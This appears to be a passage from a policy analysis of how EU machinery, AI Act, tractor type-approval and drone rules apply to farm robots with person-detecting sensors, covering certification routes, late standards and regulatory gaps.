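The Commission can add categories later, based partly on accident data that member states submit every five years. If those data don't distinguish driverless machines from others, a gap that California also faced, they will give the Commission little reason to act. The Commission can also put a category with serious potential risk in Part A because the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. This route is more promising for field robots.

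### A robot with a fixed laser scanner

Suppose the carrot robot has a laser scanner with a fixed program that applies the brakes when anything enters a set zone. The scanner uses no machine learning. If a supplier sells the scanner separately, the supplier must follow the Part B procedure for it. The robot itself isn't listed, so its manufacturer assesses the risks, tests the robot, compiles the file and signs the declaration.

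Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the first sale, but authorities can demand it later, and the company must keep it for at least ten years. Where a machine relies on sensor data for safety, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the company tested and validated the system. The regulation doesn't specify a detection rate, a type of test dummy or a number of runs, so a machine tested in five clean runs on dry paving can get the same CE mark as one tested in 299 runs in several fields.

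A company can include results from a digital twin in this file. The regulation requires the results of calculations, tests, inspections and examinations, and it doesn't exclude simulated ones. Unlike the rules for driverless road vehicles, it sets no credibility requirements for virtual tests, so the company decides for itself whether its twin is accurate enough.

### A robot whose camera has learned when to stop

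Now suppose the company replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network trained on pictures of people. The network controls when the robot stops, so it performs a safety function. Its parameters don't change after the sale, so whether it belongs in Part A depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that frozen networks count too, because their behaviour came from learning and is less predictable than an ordinary program's. Intertek sells compliance services, so it benefits from a broad reading. The regulation's wording fits a narrow reading better, because it requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise after sale from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and a frozen network has none. However, one of the grounds for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty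 about how to assess new technologies, and that uncertainty applies to frozen networks as well. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Until it does, a company that assumes the narrow reading risks having to take its robot off the market.

Under the broad reading, the company would probably choose type-examination. The alternatives are approval of its whole quality system or examination of each machine. In a type-examination, a notified body studies the safety file and a physical specimen, and carries out or commissions suitable tests. A digital twin can support the application but can't replace the specimen, and the notified body decides how much weight to give the simulated results.

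For a machine with a built-in learning system, Part A applies "in respect only of those systems", so the notified body would examine the person detection, while the manufacturer could still assess the brakes and the hoe. Someone also has to check that these parts work together, because a detector that passes its test at 4 metres is of little use on a robot that needs 5 metres to stop.

The certificate lasts at most five years, and any change that may affect safety needs additional approval. If the company retrained the network every month, repeating the 95% detection test for three postures in two kinds of light would take about 30 hours per version, or roughly 360 hours a year. The company would then have good reason to update less often, even when the new version is better.

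Type-examination also makes it harder for a manufacturer to repeat a test until the robot passes. The manufacturer must declare that it hasn't applied to another notified body, and each body must tell the others which certificates it has refused. The evaluation report is confidential, so a buyer still won't see the detection rate unless the manufacturer agrees to release the report.

A small company could avoid much of this by buying a camera system that its supplier has already had certified. The category for built-in systems covers only those that have not been sold separately, so the company could then do its own assessment of the robot. It would still have to test the camera on the robot, because certification at one mounting height doesn't show that the camera can detect a kneeling worker from another height in a carrot field.

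A knee-high laser scanner can miss a child lying on the ground, and a good camera system that uses machine learning might not. As a side effect of the law, adding the camera as a second protection could require assessment by a notified body, which the scanner alone would not. The scanner-only robot must still protect people who are lying down, but no outsider checks this before sale.

### Late standards and scarce expertise

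The Commission asked for new harmonised standards in January 2025, with the most urgent due a year later. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), copyright problems caused by a March 2024 court ruling had delayed the listing of standards shared with ISO. The European version of ISO 18497 is one of these standards. According to draft minutes from the European Commission (2026), the first list for the new regulation had not yet been published in April 2026. The list in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) supports the old directive.

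Listing ISO 18497 would be of limited help because its test procedures are optional. Standards offer even less help with learned safety functions. The standards bodies' representative told the 2025 meeting that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines seemed to use AI for safety.

Manufacturers worry about being punished for these delays. At the same meeting, the industry association EUnited asked whether makers of Part B products would be exempt from outside assessment if the standards were late. The Commission replied that the law doesn't allow such an exemption. Refusing it is safer, but could create a queue at the notified bodies.

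It is hard to judge how long the queue would be. TÜV SÜD describes itself as the first notified body for the new regulation, and Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as ‘Notified Body’* (2025) reports a second. Official recognition doesn't show that a body knows how to test a neural network for use among crops. In April 2025, the notified bodies had a working group on AI safety functions but hadn't decided which of their permanent groups would handle the subject. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) now include a sheet on the two machine-learning categories, and this may at least make the bodies' decisions more consistent.

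The Commission is also writing a guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters, on cybersecurity, seats, vibration and power lines, were available in November 2026. The two chapters that the carrot robot's makers need most, on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines, were unfinished about ten weeks before the regulation was due to apply.

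Manufacturers also object that some requirements go beyond existing technology. CEMA and two other associations made this objection to the expert group about the new rule on contact with overhead power lines. The Commission pointed to the regulation's general principle that a machine that can't fully meet a requirement with the current state of the art must come as close as possible. The same principle applies to detecting people. This is realistic because no sensor detects everyone, but without an agreed minimum, each manufacturer can argue that its own detection rate is the best available.

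Piovaccari and colleagues therefore call for worldwide agreement on test methods and pass marks, starting from the Japanese and French procedures. This would help even where manufacturers assess their own machines, because an authority could compare a company's file with an agreed minimum.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied to machinery directly, in addition to the Machinery Regulation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

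A manufacturer will therefore deal mainly with one law, and probably with one notified body. When Ireland asked in 2025 whether machines with AI would need two notified bodies, the Commission couldn't yet say. The disadvantage is that from January 2027 to August 2028, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety functions without detailed AI requirements.

An AI system in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component (or is itself the product) and the law requires an outside assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether the AI requirements apply, which include data quality, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. If a frozen network is outside Part A and its manufacturer may assess it alone, it may also be exempt from these requirements. Incident reports would be especially useful because they could provide some of the records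 that California's regulators lacked.

The amendment also clarifies that a network is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only improves performance or convenience. On the carrot robot, a program that distinguishes carrots from weeds would normally be exempt. If the same program also steers the robot, and a mistake could send it onto a road, the exemption is much harder to defend.

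Member states may now let companies test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before sale, following a plan agreed with the authorities. This could allow supervised trials on working farms with people present, whereas Monarch's trial had none. Companies can run these tests only in countries that set up a scheme.

### Driverless tractors

The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013 but applies to machinery mounted on them. Regulation 167/2013 covers vehicles built mainly to pull, push, carry or power farm equipment, with a design speed of at least 6 km/h. It therefore covers a driverless version of an ordinary tractor, but not a hoeing robot with a design speed below 6 km/h.

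Tractors need type-approval from a national authority, and technical services rather than notified bodies carry out the tests. Many of the requirements concern the driver's seat, view, controls and protection in a rollover. Piovaccari and colleagues point out that the type-approval regulation doesn't address autonomous vehicles. A tractor with a cab can get approval as a driven vehicle, but that approval is not evidence that it will stop for a child when it runs without a driver.

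The regulation has a procedure for approving tractors with new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The manufacturer has to show with test results that the tractor is at least as safe as the rules require, and the Commission has to agree. This is hard to prove without injury rates for tractors with and without the technology. The regulation also allows virtual tests for certain listed requirements, but it has no requirement for person detection that a simulated test could meet.

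As a result, a small robot must have detection or an enclosed zone, but the EU has no matching requirement for a driverless tractor weighing many times more. The Machinery Regulation does cover an implement mounted on the tractor, so the tractor and its implement fall under different laws. It is also unclear which law governs a retrofit kit like Agco's, because the regulation's exclusion for tractors extends to systems and equipment built for them.

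The AI Act will apply to tractors only indirectly. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's requirements into account when writing detailed tractor rules on AI safety components. Those rules would be the obvious place to add a requirement for person detection.

### Flight authorisation for farm drones

Drone law regulates each kind of flight as well as the aircraft. Drones in the EU's lowest-risk category may not drop material, so spraying normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. The operator, often a farmer or contractor, has to supply a risk assessment. The usual method is SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), which an international group of aviation authorities developed.

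The operator first works out the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the air risk from the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Measures such as closing the area can reduce the ground risk. The two results together give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). The higher the level, the more reliable the operator's safety measures must be and the stronger the evidence for them:

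| Assurance | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Low | The operator declares that the measure is good enough |
| Medium | The operator supplies evidence, such as tests, analysis, simulation or operating experience |
| High | A competent third party confirms that the measure is good enough |

SORA explicitly accepts simulation. At the medium level, for example, an operator can use flight tests or simulation to show that its emergency procedures work, provided the aviation authority judges the simulation valid for that purpose. From SAIL IV upwards, the European aviation safety agency, EASA, also examines the drone's design, and SAIL V and VI require a full type certificate.

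Most spraying needs far less. A drone 3 metres across that flies low over a closed field, away from airports, would typically reach only SAIL I or II, where declarations are enough for many of the measures. This is reasonable for bystanders, who shouldn't be in the field, but SORA's ground risk covers only people who aren't involved in the flight. The assistant injured in Fukushima was part of the crew, so having that person nine metres from the drone would not have raised the level or the amount of evidence required.
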